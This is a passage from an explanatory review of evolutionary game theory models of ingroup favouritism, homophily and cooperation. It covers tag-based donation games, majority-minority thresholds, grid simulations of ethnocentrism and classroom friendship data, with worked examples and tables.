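H is the number of values the trait can take on that layer, and σ is the structure coefficient that Nowak and colleagues use for other kinds of population structure. If the trait has only one value or never mutates, σ is 1, as in a well-mixed population. With ν = 3 and rare strategy mutation, σ is 1.3 for two values, 2.8 for ten and 6 for an unlimited number. Ten values are enough for the running example, because 2 × 2.8 − 1 = 4.6, which is more than 3. Simulations of 50 individuals under weak selection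 agreed closely with the theory.

More frequent strategy mutation lowers σ towards 1, but it doesn't always reduce cooperation. Random strategies cooperate half the time on average, so mutation raises cooperation where selection keeps it below one half. In a population of 50 with R, S, T and P equal to 3, 0, 5 and 1, Chen and colleagues found that cooperation rose steadily as strategy mutation became more frequent.

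In the donation game, the rule becomes b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1). When μ is close to zero, substituting the formula for σ gives the threshold above which maximal favouritism does best in Fu and colleagues' model, with H in place of M. Chen and colleagues show that their threshold also matches the one in Tarnita and colleagues' set model when each individual belongs to one set, whatever the strategy mutation rate. With unlimited trait values, it equals the threshold that Antal and colleagues derived for a variant of their own model in which every mutation creates a completely new tag.

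### Why the thresholds agree

Suppose a population has 10 reds and 90 blues, and nobody helps outsiders. Five of the reds are cooperators and five are defectors. If a red cooperator meets everyone, she loses 9 points by helping the other nine reds and gains 12 from the four who help her. Her 90 meetings with blues don't change her score, so her total is 3. If she meets only reds, her total is still 3, because she gives and receives the same help.

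The payoffs of all the others match in the same way, whatever the mix of tags and strategies. So as long as nobody helps outsiders, the two populations evolve identically, even under strong selection. Fu and colleagues' model also includes people who help outsiders, and there the agreement depends on weak selection, which keeps the effects of meeting insiders and outsiders separate.

Partial biases can be equivalent too. If two cooperators meet half the time and always help when they meet, each averages 0.5 × 2 = 1. If they always meet but each helps half the time, independently of the other, the four possible outcomes are equally likely, and each cooperator again averages (2 + 3 − 1 + 0)/4 = 1.

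This works only because benefits and costs add together. Suppose two people who help each other at the same time each gain an extra 1. Meeting half the time now gives each of them 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, but helping half the time gives (3 + 3 − 1 + 0)/4 = 1.25, because both help in only a quarter of their meetings. *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* derives the condition for biased helping in any game with two strategies. That condition includes the chance that both sides help at once, multiplied by R − S − T + P, which is zero in the donation game.

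### Where the agreement ends

Meeting an outsider may cost or bring in something even if neither side helps. Perhaps surprisingly, this alone does not move the threshold under weak selection. Cooperators and defectors meet equally many outsiders on average, so the extra payoff changes both averages by the same amount. For tags that never recur and rare strategy mutation, the condition of Antal and colleagues for general games is

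T − S < (R − P)(1 + ν)(3 + 2ν)/(3 + ν).

The factor after (R − P) equals Chen and colleagues' σ for unlimited trait values. But individuals receive P from every outsider in the first model and nothing from outsiders in the second.

Under stronger selection, the two models should give different results. If fruitless meetings lower payoffs, people with common tags do better because they meet fewer outsiders. The population then concentrates in fewer groups, which makes it harder for cooperators to separate from defectors. Meetings that raised payoffs would instead favour rare tags and have the opposite effect. If each fruitless meeting lowers a person's payoff by 0.2, that person does better by turning outsiders away than by meeting them and withholding help.

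Accounting for time can also distinguish the two preferences. Both kinds of model add up payoffs over all partners, so each member of a fully cooperative group earns 18 in a group of 10 and 98 in a group of 50. If people could immediately replace every refused meeting with one inside their group, members of both groups would earn 2 per meeting and the larger group would lose its advantage. Chen and colleagues simulated something similar by dividing each person's payoff by the number of interactions. The distribution of strategies kept its general shape but became flatter, because payoffs differed less between individuals.

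Finally, the equality assumes that outsiders would not have helped. If they would have, refusing to meet them leaves an individual worse off than meeting them without helping, as happened with Mara.

### Two traits at once

Under weak selection, the payoffs on one layer do not affect cooperation on the other, even though payoffs from both layers jointly determine who reproduces. Each new strategy combines two independently chosen probabilities, so people who cooperate on the first layer are no more or less likely to cooperate on the second. Success on the second layer therefore benefits first-layer cooperators and defectors equally, on average.

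One trait can still affect cooperation on the other layer by limiting the values the other trait can take. If the first trait has ten values and each allows only three values of the second, H is 10 on the first layer and 3 on the second, however many values the second trait has in the whole population. With ν = 3 and rare strategy mutation, the thresholds are 2.1 on the first layer and 4.6 on the second. With b = 3 and c = 1, selection would then favour cooperation on the first layer and defection on the second among the same people.

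Chen and colleagues also merged the two layers into one, requiring either a match on both traits or a match on at least one. With three values per trait and the same mutation rates as before, keeping the layers separate requires b/c above 4.6. Requiring both traits to match lowers this threshold to 2.2, because the nine trait combinations work like nine groups. Accepting a match on one trait raises it to 7.7. Tarnita and colleagues found the same pattern for people who belong to several sets.

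The layers stop being independent when selection is stronger. In simulations with the same prisoner's dilemma on both layers, people cooperated less at intermediate selection strengths than with a single layer, though more than with a single layer at twice the selection strength. Pairing the prisoner's dilemma with a snowdrift game, in which cooperating is the better reply to a defector, reduced cooperation in both games. A threshold for one kind of interaction may therefore overstate how easily cooperation evolves among people whose success depends on several kinds.

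### When similarity is a matter of degree

Real people see others as more or less similar to themselves, not just as perfect matches or complete strangers. *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* assumes that a cooperator's chance of helping falls by a constant factor with each step of difference between two tags. When tags have very many dimensions, helping people one step away half as often as exact matches gives the same threshold as helping only exact matches when tags mutate half as fast. In this case, with ν = 3 and rare strategy mutation, the threshold is 1.4 if cooperators help only exact matches, 1.9 if they help people one step away half as often, and 5.8 if they help them 90% as often. In the donation game, these figures also apply to cooperators who help everyone they meet but meet people less often the more their tags differ.

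Chen and colleagues simulated imperfect homophily in other games. Each trait had three values in a row. People met those with a neighbouring value half as often as those with their own, and people at opposite ends never met. Average cooperation fell in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. But conditions were already poor for cooperation, since the formula gives a σ of about 1.24 for their parameters, while the prisoner's dilemma requires more than 2.5 and the snowdrift game more than 1.33. The simulations therefore confirm that looser matching hurts cooperators, but not that it can turn a favourable environment into an unfavourable one.

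In *Phenotype affinity mediated interactions can facilitate the evolution of cooperation* (Wu, Fu and Wang, 2018), the degree of contact itself evolves. Individuals choose how many traits to display from a common list, and each displayed trait reduces their payoff by a fixed amount. Two individuals play the prisoner's dilemma with a probability proportional to the number of displayed traits they share. Cooperators help everyone they play with, so the only bias is in who plays whom.

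When displaying traits barely reduces payoffs, defectors are clearly more common, especially those who display many traits and so gain access to many cooperators. When it reduces payoffs enough, cooperators who display very few traits become the most successful. Displaying fewer traits reduces cooperators' contact with each other, but it reduces their contact with defectors much more. For example, with a list of 20 traits, two cooperators who inherited the same two traits play in 10% of their meetings, while a defector displaying two random traits plays with them in only 1%, on average. If everyone displays ten traits, the figures are 50% and 25%.

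Wu and colleagues compare these few traits to a secret handshake. The handshake is hard for defectors to copy, partly because a mutant in the model gets a random strategy and a random set of traits at the same time. A cooperator's child therefore rarely becomes a defector with its parent's traits. As in Traulsen and Nowak's model, mutations that changed only behaviour would make cooperation harder.

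### When some mixing helps

In all these models, cooperators do best when they restrict their contacts or their help as sharply as possible. Chiang and Takahashi (2011), in *Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity*, found an exception. People in their model may start a chain of help, pass on help they received to someone else, do both, or do neither. Those who do both are "perfect cooperators", and those who only pass help on are "reciprocal cooperators". The simulations began with 100 people, split equally among the four types, and used b = 5 and c = 3. Every five rounds, each person copied the most successful person among their neighbours and themselves.

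At first each type had its own separate network. Chiang and Takahashi then redirected some of the links to other types and searched for the arrangements that suited each type best. Perfect cooperators reached about 70% of the population on average in networks where they kept 90% of their links among themselves and redirected the rest to reciprocal cooperators. Reciprocal cooperators were usually the first to become perfect cooperators, followed by the other helpers and then the defectors. Without links between types, nobody could have copied another type, and perfect cooperators would have stayed at 25%. But too many links to other types exposed them to people who took help without passing it on.

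The 70% is a best case, because the search selected networks for this result. Defectors reached 99% in the networks that suited them best. People are also initially sorted by behaviour, which gives cooperators an advantage that tags alone could not provide. Mixing helps cooperation spread here because the same links determine whom people help and whom they imitate. In the model of Chen and colleagues, people can already imitate anyone, so meeting outsiders does not help cooperation spread.

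### Similar partners and similar role models

*Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals* (Masuda, 2013) separates whom people imitate from whom they meet. Everyone meets everyone, and nobody's behaviour depends on their partner's group. But the population has two groups whose members value the game's outcomes differently, and people imitate only members of their own group.

This can produce opposite behaviour in the two groups. In a snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck until someone clears the road. A clear road adds V to each driver's payoff, and the work subtracts 1, split equally if both shovel. Shovelling gives a higher payoff than waiting as long as the share of people who shovel is below (2V − 2)/(2V − 1). If V is 2 for one group and 1.5 for the other, these limits are 67% and 50%. If the first group makes up 60% of the population, it is stable for all its members to shovel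 while nobody in the other group does, because 60% is below the first group's limit and above the second's. Masuda shows that even a slight difference in payoffs can produce this split. An observer would see a helpful group and an unhelpful one, although everyone treats insiders and outsiders alike.

Preferring to imitate similar others does not promote cooperation in the donation game, because defectors still earn more than cooperators within each group. It can preserve differences between groups in some games, but it does not direct help towards cooperators.

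The models differ in where they place the bias:

| Model | Whom people meet | Whom cooperators help | Whom people imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antal and colleagues | Everyone | Only those with the same tag | Anyone |
| Fu and colleagues on favouritism | Everyone | Insiders and outsiders at separately evolving rates | Anyone |
| Chen and colleagues | Only those with the same trait | Those they meet | Anyone |
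| Wu and colleagues | Mostly those who display the same traits | Those they meet | Anyone |
| Chiang and Takahashi | Mostly those who behave alike | Random neighbours | The most successful neighbour |
| Masuda | Everyone | Everyone | Only their own group |

### What is lost when groups cooperate only internally

Suppose 100 people form two groups of 50, each pair can meet once, and b = 3 and c = 1. If everyone cooperates with everyone, each person earns 2 from each of 99 others, or 198. If people cooperate only within their own group, each earns 98, and the population loses 10,000 in total, or 51% of the possible gains. With ten groups of ten, each person earns 18 and the loss is 91%. Having more groups makes it easier for selection to favour cooperation among insiders, but it also increases the loss.

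People lose as much by refusing to meet outsiders as by meeting them without helping, unless they can replace the refused meetings. If they can, they lose less by refusing. With two large groups, a person who accepts only insiders turns away one outsider, on average, for every insider she meets. If a refusal takes no time, she earns 2 per round, as much as under universal cooperation. If it takes a quarter of a round, she earns 1.6, and if it takes a full round, she earns 1. People who meet outsiders but don't help them always average 1.

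Even with instant replacement, refusing outsiders lowers a player's payoff if outsiders' help is worth more than insiders' help. If help from an outsider were worth 5 instead of 3, universal cooperation would yield an average payoff of 3 per round, and someone who refused outsiders could get at most 2.

These losses are relative to universal cooperation, which selection does not favour in Fu and colleagues' model. Compared with universal defection, in which everyone earns nothing, each person gains 98 when people cooperate within two groups of 50.

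## What changes when the groups differ in size or in how biased they are?

The two groups of 50 in the last example lose equally when they stop helping each other, because they have the same size and the same bias. With a majority and a minority, cooperation may survive in one group and disappear from the other. If one group avoids the other, the avoided group may lose more than the group avoiding it.

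### A majority and a minority

In the model of Bilancini and colleagues, a large population is divided into two groups with fixed shares β and 1 − β. Within each group, strategies that earn more become more common. The four pure strategies are helping everyone, helping only insiders (parochialism), helping only outsiders, and helping nobody (egoism). A person meets someone with the same strategy with probability α (p in the paper), and otherwise meets a random member of the population.

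The paper illustrates this with Christians and Muslims. People who want to help only Christians go to church, and people who want to help only Muslims go to a mosque. Those who want to help everybody join secular volunteering groups, and those who want to help nobody go to bars and clubs. Strategy alone determines where people go, so a Muslim who wanted to help only Christians would go to church.

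Helping only outsiders always earns less than egoism, so it dies out. From then on, everyone who helps only Christians is a Christian. Let B be the average help that a member of a group receives from a random partner. B depends on her group but not on her strategy, because a random partner sees only her group. If her group has share β, her average payoff per meeting is:

| Strategy | Payoff |
|---|---|
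| Helps everyone | α(b − c) + (1 − α)(B − c) |
| Helps only insiders | α(b − c) + (1 − α)(B − βc) |
| Helps nobody | (1 − α)B |

Parochialism earns more than universal cooperation for any α below 1, because helping outsiders brings no extra help in return. Both strategies receive b from partners with the same strategy and B from random partners, but a parochial player saves c whenever a random partner is an outsider.

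This result depends on matching people by their whole strategy. If people who take the same action are instead more likely to meet, which Bilancini and colleagues call action assortativity, universal cooperation can survive when α is high enough. This is probably because someone who helps an outsider is then more likely to be matched with an outsider who helps in return.

### The size threshold

Parochialism earns more than egoism if α(b − c) > (1 − α)βc. The left side is the gain from meeting other parochial insiders, and the right side is the cost of helping insiders met at random. Solving for α gives

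α > βc/[b − (1 − β)c].

In their 2021 discussion paper, Bilancini and colleagues make a sign error in the denominator, writing it as b − (β − 1)c, which equals b + (1 − β)c. The payoffs in the same paper lead to the formula above, and they use the correct sign in a May 2022 working paper and in the 2024 journal version. With b = 3 and c = 1, the correct thresholds are 0.26 for a group with 70% of the population and 0.13 for one with 30%. The misprinted formula would give 0.21 and 0.08.

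Small groups need less assortment because their members meet fewer insiders by chance. The condition is equivalent to

α/[α + (1 − α)β] > c/b,

where the left side is the share of a parochial player's help that goes to people whom she met because they have the same strategy. At α = 0.2, that share is 45% in the smaller group and 26% in the larger one, and it has to exceed one third. Having more groups helped cooperation in the model of Fu and colleagues for a similar reason. As β approaches 1, there are no outsiders left, and the condition becomes the familiar αb > c.

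At α = 0.2, the minority therefore becomes parochial and the majority egoistic, whatever mix of strategies the population starts with. If everyone else in the minority is parochial, a parochial member earns 0.88 per meeting and a defector earns 0.72. In a parochial majority, a parochial member would earn 1.52 and a defector 1.68, so defectors would spread until nobody in the majority helped or earned anything. The majority ends up earning less than the minority, although it would have earned more if both had remained parochial.

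### How much cooperation remains

A member of a parochial group helps in a fraction α + (1 − α)β of her meetings. At α = 0.2, minority members help in 44% of their meetings, but only 13% of decisions across the whole population are cooperative. If α rises from just below 0.26 to just above it, the majority becomes parochial too, and overall cooperation jumps from 14% to 69%.

Bilancini and colleagues also consider dividing a group into smaller ones. The next table applies their formulas to the running example:

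| Groups | Cooperation at α = 0.2 | Cooperation at α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 30% | 13% | 71% |
| 70%, 15%, 15% | 10% | 67% |
| 35%, 35%, 30% | 47% | 53% |

Dividing an egoistic majority can make its parts small enough to sustain cooperation, whereas dividing a group that already cooperates only turns some insiders into outsiders. The paper concludes that subcultures can increase cooperation in large groups but not in small ones. It also concludes that immigration may increase average cooperation if only the minority is parochial, though it acknowledges that the immigrants then receive all the benefits unless the government redistributes them. Both conclusions assume that α stays the same when the groups change.

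A more basic weakness is that α applies to defectors as well. A Christian defector would earn more at church, where many people are willing to help Christians, than in a bar. The model rules out this choice by pairing him with another defector with probability α. According to *Positive negative selective assortment*, Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza, who studied this matching rule in 1982, interpreted it as structural assortment. That interpretation suits offspring who live near their relatives better than people who can choose where to go. The size thresholds are derived for a given α, so they don't explain how a population could maintain it.

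### When one group avoids the other

Groups may also differ in how willing they are to interact with outsiders. If both sides must agree, the number of interactions between groups is proportional to the product of the two groups' w_out values. Suppose there are 70 reds and 30 blues, each pair meets once, and everyone accepts insiders. Reds accept 90% of blues, but blues accept only 20% of reds, so 18% of mixed meetings lead to an interaction. The average person then has these interactions:

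| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| With insiders | 69 | 29 |
| With outsiders | 5.4 | 12.6 |
| Share with outsiders | 7% | 30% |
| Payoff lost if everyone always helps | 25% | 58% |

The last row compares each person's payoff with what she would earn if nobody refused anyone. Blues lose more than twice as much as reds because outsiders make up a larger part of their possible partners. If instead the reds refused 80% of outsiders and the blues refused 10%, every number in the table would be the same. A minority can therefore lose most of its possible interactions because the majority avoids it, however open its own members are.

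The less willing group has more influence over contact. Interactions between the groups would rise by 11% if the reds began to accept all blues, but by 50% if the blues accepted 30% of reds instead of 20%.

Although Blues are the group avoiding contact, a much larger share of their interactions is with outsiders. A single number for the whole network does not show differences between the groups. Complexity Science Hub's *CSH study shows a better way of measuring homophily* gives the example of male-dominated sciences, where senior men have the resources to shape their collaboration networks, so men may favour men more or less strongly than women favour women. *Homophily in Complex Networks* describes several measures that can be calculated separately for each group. These measures are most informative about preferences when one person can create a tie alone, for example by naming someone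 as a friend.

Avoidance can also undermine cooperation inside the smaller group. Suppose the reds and blues follow the model of Bilancini and colleagues with α = 0.2, and everyone can immediately replace a refused partner. About 70% of a blue person's random interactions are now with other blues, compared with 30% before. This means more of a parochial player's help goes to random insiders, including any defectors. The blues now need as much assortment as a group with 70% of the population, so their threshold rises from 0.13 to 0.26 and cooperation among them collapses. If refused partners are not replaced, nothing changes, because neither group was helping outsiders anyway.

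### Why small groups may be more open

A group's size can affect how willing its members are to meet outsiders. In *A Simple Model of Homophily in Social Networks*, Currarini, Matheson and Vega-Redondo (2016) consider people who want to meet many different partners. Searching within one's own group is free, while searching the whole population has a fixed cost. In a small group, people often meet the same person again. Ten random draws yield about 6.5 different people from a group of 10, 9.6 from a group of 100, and almost 10 from a population of 1,000. If the fixed cost equals the value of one extra partner, only members of the group of 10 will search the whole population.

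In data on American high school friendships and marriages, Currarini and colleagues found that groups with more people were more likely to keep to themselves, even when they compared groups with the same share of the population. The threshold for parochialism, by contrast, depends on that share.

If one person can create a tie alone, a small group that opens up meets every other group in proportion to that group's size. If both sides must consent, it meets only other groups that have opened up, so small groups are over-represented among one another's partners. Every group staying closed can also be an equilibrium, since nobody gains from the effort of searching among outsiders who aren't searching. Because people in this model have no preference for their own type, it can explain why a majority avoids outsiders without disliking them. It can't explain whether the members of either group cooperate,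 because they have no opportunity to help or defect.

Groups can also differ in what their members can do. Jia, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetric interaction preference induces cooperation in human-agent hybrid game*, simulated a prisoner's dilemma on a grid with equal numbers of "humans" and "agents". Both are simulated players who imitate others, but humans can treat each neighbour differently, while agents must treat all neighbours alike. The basic model splits a fixed total weight between payoffs from a player's own kind and payoffs from the other kind. Cooperation improved when the other kind had the larger weight, and agents then formed highly cooperative clusters. A bias towards outsiders can help cooperation when the outsiders behave more flexibly, though both groups have the same bias in this model.

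### The homophily trap

Favouring insiders also changes how many ties people have. *Stronger together?* (Oliveira, Neuhäuser and Karimi, 2024) describes a "homophily trap", in which a minority's stronger preference for insiders reduces its opportunities in a network. The result is about visibility, measured by the average number of ties, and involves no game, payoffs or selection.

In this model, a group with a tendency h to form ties with insiders has a tendency 1 − h to form them with outsiders. The chance of a tie between two people from different groups is the average of their groups' outward tendencies, so an open group can still form ties with a closed one. The next table shows what happens in a network of 1,000 people when the minority's h rises by 0.1:

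| Minority's share | Change in minority's average ties | Change in majority's average ties |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −20 | −10 |
| 30% | −5 | −15 |
| 40% | +10 | −20 |

A minority that makes up 20% of the network gains 20 ties per person with insiders but loses 40 with outsiders. Its net loss is larger than the majority's, so it falls further behind. In large networks, this happens whenever the minority's share is below 25%. Oliveira and colleagues describe a 30% minority as gaining ties, but by their formula it loses some and improves only relative to the majority. The minority's average number of ties per person increases only if its share is above one third.

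The 25% threshold does not depend on how closed the majority is, because the two groups' tendencies add together. It would if ties between groups needed both sides' consent. In that case, with a majority whose h is 0.9 and ties inside groups forming as before, the minority would fall further behind only if its share were below about 8%, because it would have few outside ties to lose. The trap is therefore most relevant where a minority can form ties with the majority without the majority's consent.

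A small group may thus sustain cooperation among its members more easily but lose more by turning inward. When b = 3 and c = 1, a 20% minority needs an α of only 0.09 to become parochial, but it is also well within the range where stronger homophily widens the gap in ties.

### Opportunity and preference in classrooms

The models above keep preferences fixed when group sizes change. In *Contact, conflict, or opportunity?*, Cartier van Dissel, Lintner and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is realistic, using friendship and rejection nominations from nearly 5,000 students in 228 Czech classrooms. Whether students were grouped by gender, ethnicity or socio-economic status, the share of friends from a student's own group was lower in classrooms with more students from other groups. The lower share could mean that contact makes students more open, but it could also occur without any change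 in preference.

Suppose a girl choosing between one girl and one boy would pick the girl 80% of the time. In a class with 14 other girls and 5 boys, her first choice is a girl 92% of the time. With 5 other girls and 14 boys, this falls to 59%. If she has already named four of those five girls, the chance that her next choice is a girl drops to 22%. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for this shrinking pool to estimate the underlying preference, which is the chance of choosing an insider when one insider and one outsider are available.

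For gender, the preference for insiders became stronger as the other group grew. Girls' estimated preference for girls rises from 0.72 when boys make up 30% of their classmates to 0.89 when boys make up 70%. The corresponding rise for boys is from 0.77 to 0.88. The share of same-gender friends still falls, because the stronger preference doesn't fully offset having fewer same-gender classmates. The researchers expect a girl in a mostly male class, or a boy in a mostly female one, to have fewer friends, because such students have few classmates of their own gender and are also less inclined to choose the others.

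For ethnicity, the estimated change in preference was close to zero, but most classes had few non-Czech students, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a change almost as large as the one among boys. Preferences based on socio-economic status were close to neutral, and the evidence was mixed on whether they became slightly stronger as the other group grew.

Schools mostly assign students to classes, so students with particular preferences are less likely to have chosen particular classes. But the study compares different classes at one point in time, so it didn't observe the same students responding to a change in their class. Its results support treating preference and opportunity as separate quantities and, at least for gender, count against assuming that w_in and w_out stay constant when group sizes change.

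## What does living side by side on a grid or network add?

When offspring settle next to their parents, most of an individual's neighbours are relatives. Ancestry then limits whom an individual can interact with, much as a school limits which classmates a student can choose from. Biologists call such a population viscous. *The evolution of ethnocentrism* simulates a viscous population whose members carry visible tags. *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive* (Hammond and Axelrod, 2006) builds up to this model from a simpler one, adding viscosity and tags first separately and then together.

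### A grid with four colours

The grid has 50 × 50 cells, and its opposite edges join, so every cell has four neighbours. A cell holds at most one individual. Each individual inherits a tag, which is one of four colours, and two separate rules: whether to help neighbours of its own colour and whether to help neighbours of other colours. This gives four strategies: helping everyone, only insiders, only outsiders, or nobody. The grid starts empty, and every period has four steps:

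1. **Immigration.** One individual with random traits enters.
2. **Interaction.** Everyone begins with a 12% chance of reproducing. Each pair of neighbours plays the donation game once. Giving help lowers an individual's chance by 1 percentage point, and receiving help raises it by 3.
3. **Reproduction.** In random order, individuals get one chance each to reproduce. The offspring needs an empty cell next to its parent. It inherits all three traits, each of which mutates with a probability of 0.5%.
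4. **Death.** Each individual dies with a probability of 10%.

The benefit and cost are the same as in the running example, but selection is strong. An individual who exchanges help with four neighbours has a 20% chance of reproducing, compared with 12% for one who lives alone. Nobody remembers past meetings, so reciprocity is impossible.

Over the last 100 of 2,000 periods, averaged across ten runs, 76% of individuals were parochial, or what Hammond and Axelrod call ethnocentric or contingent altruists. That is three times the share expected without selection. Another 13% helped everyone, 9% helped nobody and 2% helped only outsiders. Individuals helped in 74% of their decisions. If the strategies were spread evenly, these figures imply that about 80% of meetings were between members of the same group.

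The result held when Hammond and Axelrod halved or doubled the width of the grid or the rates of immigration, mutation or death. At least 83% of the population still helped insiders, whether or not they also helped outsiders. Helpers also took over a grid that began full of defectors and received no immigrants.

### Why parochial clusters win at their borders

Offspring usually share their parent's colour and strategy, so each successful immigrant founds a cluster of similar individuals. Once the clusters touch, their members compete for the cells that deaths leave empty. Suppose two such competitors have different colours, and each has two neighbours from its own cluster, one from the other cluster and one empty cell. Their chances of reproducing are:

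| First cluster against second cluster | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Parochial against defectors | 16% | 12% |
| Parochial against universal cooperators | 19% | 15% |
| Parochial against those who help only outsiders | 19% | 11% |
| Universal cooperators against defectors | 15% | 15% |

Parochial clusters beat all three alternatives. They beat universal cooperators because universal cooperators help them across the border and get no help back. Universal cooperators only draw with defectors of another colour, because their losses at the border cancel out their gains from helping one another.

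A defector inside a parochial cluster of its own colour does even better at first: with four helpful neighbours, it has a 24% chance of reproducing, against 20% for a parochial individual in the same position. Its descendants spread, like the red defectors in Traulsen and Nowak's model, but only into adjacent cells. Soon most of their neighbours are also defectors, their chances of reproducing fall towards 12%, and a parochial cluster of another colour can displace them. Hammond and Axelrod note that parochial individuals therefore have fewer offspring than defectors in the same cluster, but more grandchildren on average.

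### Local reproduction as a source of assortment

The clusters produce the assortment that cooperation requires. Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen (2004), in *Altruism via Kin-Selection Strategies That Rely on Arbitrary Tags*, measured it in an earlier version of the model, which keeps the population at 2,000 and places offspring in the nearest available cell. They extended Hamilton's rule to two traits that evolve together. Apart from a small indirect effect of each trait on the other, selection favours helping insiders if r_in b > c, and helping outsiders if r_out b > c. Parochialism therefore spreads when

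r_in > c/b > r_out.

Here r_in = (q − p)/(1 − p), where p is the share of the population that helps insiders, and q is the share of those receiving this help who also help insiders. If helpers and non-helpers have the same number of insider neighbours, r_in is assortment as defined above, P_C − P_D, measured among insiders. The measure for outsiders is defined in the same way.

Both values start at zero because the first individuals are placed at random. After 25 generations, r_in was 0.63 and r_out was still close to zero. After 2,000 generations, r_in was 0.33, close to the threshold of one third for b = 3 and c = 1, and r_out was −0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By then about 91% of the population helped insiders, so an r_in of 0.33 means that roughly 94% of a helper's insider neighbours also helped insiders, compared with 61% of a non-helper's.

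The success of the clusters causes r_in to decline. In a large cluster, two neighbours of the same colour may descend from parents who lived far apart. Individuals deep inside a cluster also receive the most help and have the most offspring, many of whom must settle at a distance. Relatedness between neighbours falls until selection barely favours helping insiders, which stops this behaviour from spreading to everyone.

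### What tags add to clustering

Since clustering already surrounds cooperators with cooperators, tags may seem unnecessary. Hammond and Axelrod tested this by running the model with and without tags, and with and without a grid. The table shows how often individuals helped:

| | No tags | Four tags |
|---|---|---|
| Random meetings, no grid | 4.6% | 14.5% |
| Grid | 75.3% | 74.2% |
| Grid, with the cost of helping doubled | 14.0% | 56.1% |
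| Grid, with half of all meetings random | 44.4% | 57.5% |

At the standard cost, tags do not increase the total amount of help. They raise the share of helpers, meaning individuals who help either insiders only or everyone, from 74% to 89%, but most of these helpers now refuse to help about a fifth of their neighbours. Tags become important when the cost of helping is high, and the border example shows why. At c = 1, universal cooperators and defectors of another colour have equal chances of reproducing. At c = 2, the universal cooperators have a 12% chance against the defectors' 15%, while parochial individuals still have the advantage over defectors, by 14% to 12%.

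For at least half of the population to be helpers, the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) must exceed about 2.1 without tags and 1.3 with them. Even 2.1 is well below the 4 that Nowak and colleagues' formula gives for a square grid. Their grid is always full, so a cooperator's offspring often displaces another cooperator, whereas clusters in this model can grow into empty cells. The empty cells and stronger selection probably explain the difference.

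Two colours also worked almost as well as four. With two, 87% of individuals were helpers, and they helped in 78% of decisions. In the well-mixed models, cooperation with only two groups required a very high b/c, because the tag has to separate relatives from everyone else. On the grid, location already separates most relatives from strangers, so the tag only has to exclude some of the remaining strangers. For the same reason, cooperation fell only slightly when individuals misread a neighbour's colour 10% of the time.

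Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011), in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One’s Children Close Fuels It*, tracked cooperation over time on a grid, with and without tags. When they placed offspring in random cells, cooperation never became established in either case. When they placed offspring next to their parents, cooperation rose equally fast in both cases for about 300 periods, until the grid filled up and clusters began to collide. After that, cooperation declined without tags if the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was low. The gap in cooperation between the versions with and without tags was more than 40 percentage points at b/c = 2 and less than 10 at b/c = 4.

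Kaznatcheev and Shultz conclude that local reproduction creates cooperation and tags maintain it. They also argue that parochial individuals live off universal cooperators more than they suppress them, because cooperation declines on the crowded grid even without parochial individuals. This holds when the cost of helping is high. At the standard cost, however, universal cooperators make up 74% of the population without tags and 13% with them, so parochial competitors must be the main reason for their decline.

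Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, goes further and reports that more cooperation evolves when groups are removed from the model. The comparison at the standard cost is consistent with this, but the difference is only about one percentage point. The comparison at double the cost shows that it is not a general rule. In the version by Axelrod and colleagues, making all tags look alike reduced cooperation from 91% to 16% even at the standard cost. Offspring in that version often settle further from their parents, so location is a poorer guide to kinship and tags are more useful. When the researchers reduced the empty space from 20% to 10% of the grid, offspring settled even further away and cooperation fell to 60% despite the tags. Placing offspring at random reduced it to 0.1%.

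Bausch also found, and this is harder to dispute, that small changes in where offspring settle greatly affect how often parochialism evolves, and that local interaction is not enough for it to evolve unless most of that interaction is with close relatives. The grid model is thus mainly a model of kin selection in which colour is a rough sign of kinship. It can describe culture if newcomers copy both their colour and their behaviour from the same neighbour. It fits ethnic groups of millions less well, because the favouritism to be explained there is mostly towards fellow members who are strangers.

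### Moving around

De, Gelfand and colleagues (2015), in *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited*, made two changes to the grid model. In every period, each individual moves to a random empty cell with probability m. Individuals also have memories, which they use in one of two inherited ways. Group-based individuals respond to a neighbour according to their last encounter with anyone of that neighbour's colour, with separate rules for insiders and outsiders. Individual-based ones ignore colour and respond to what that neighbour did last time. In either case, the rule can be to always cooperate, always defect, copy the last move (tit-for-tat) or do the opposite.

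After 30,000 periods without movement, 75% of the population was group-based, and most of them always helped insiders and never helped outsiders. When movement (m) exceeded 0.02, about 80% were individual-based, and about 70% of those played tit-for-tat. Movement breaks up the clusters, so individuals meet outsiders more often and can no longer rely on exchanges with insiders. It also makes colour less informative, because members of a group are less likely to share a strategy.

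This result requires memory. Without it, defection is likely to replace parochialism in a mixed population, as the runs with random placement showed. Even with memory, cooperation broke down when m was above 0.1. Movement therefore replaces group bias with reciprocity only within a limited range, where neighbours still stay together long enough to respond to each other.

Real societies are hard to place in that range. De and colleagues call 0.08 a high rate, since 8% of the population then moves every period. But individuals live only about ten periods, so roughly one in six ever moves at m = 0.02, and about half do at m = 0.1. Most people in rich countries move at least once, though seldom to a random place among complete strangers.

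De and colleagues also compared the 50 US states, measuring mobility by the share of residents born in another state or country. In more mobile states, people expressed more interest in other cultures (a correlation of 0.61) and scored higher on the personality trait of openness to experience (0.32). They agreed less often that Americans should always buy American products (−0.65) or that the government should restrict imports (−0.58).

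This evidence is too weak to verify that mobility reduces hostility to outsiders, although the researchers present it as verification. The questions about imports measure economic nationalism, not how people treat members of another group. Open-minded people may also be more likely to move, or to choose certain states. De and colleagues acknowledge that the reason for moving matters too, since people who relocate to be among their own group could strengthen the clusters instead of dissolving them.

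### Learning about outsiders as a block

The group-based individuals in this model inherit their habit of judging a whole group by one encounter. Psychologists have found a similar tendency in people to see outsiders as more alike than insiders, called outgroup homogeneity bias. In *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, Montrey and Shultz (2019) asked what happens if people have this bias but learn everything else from experience.

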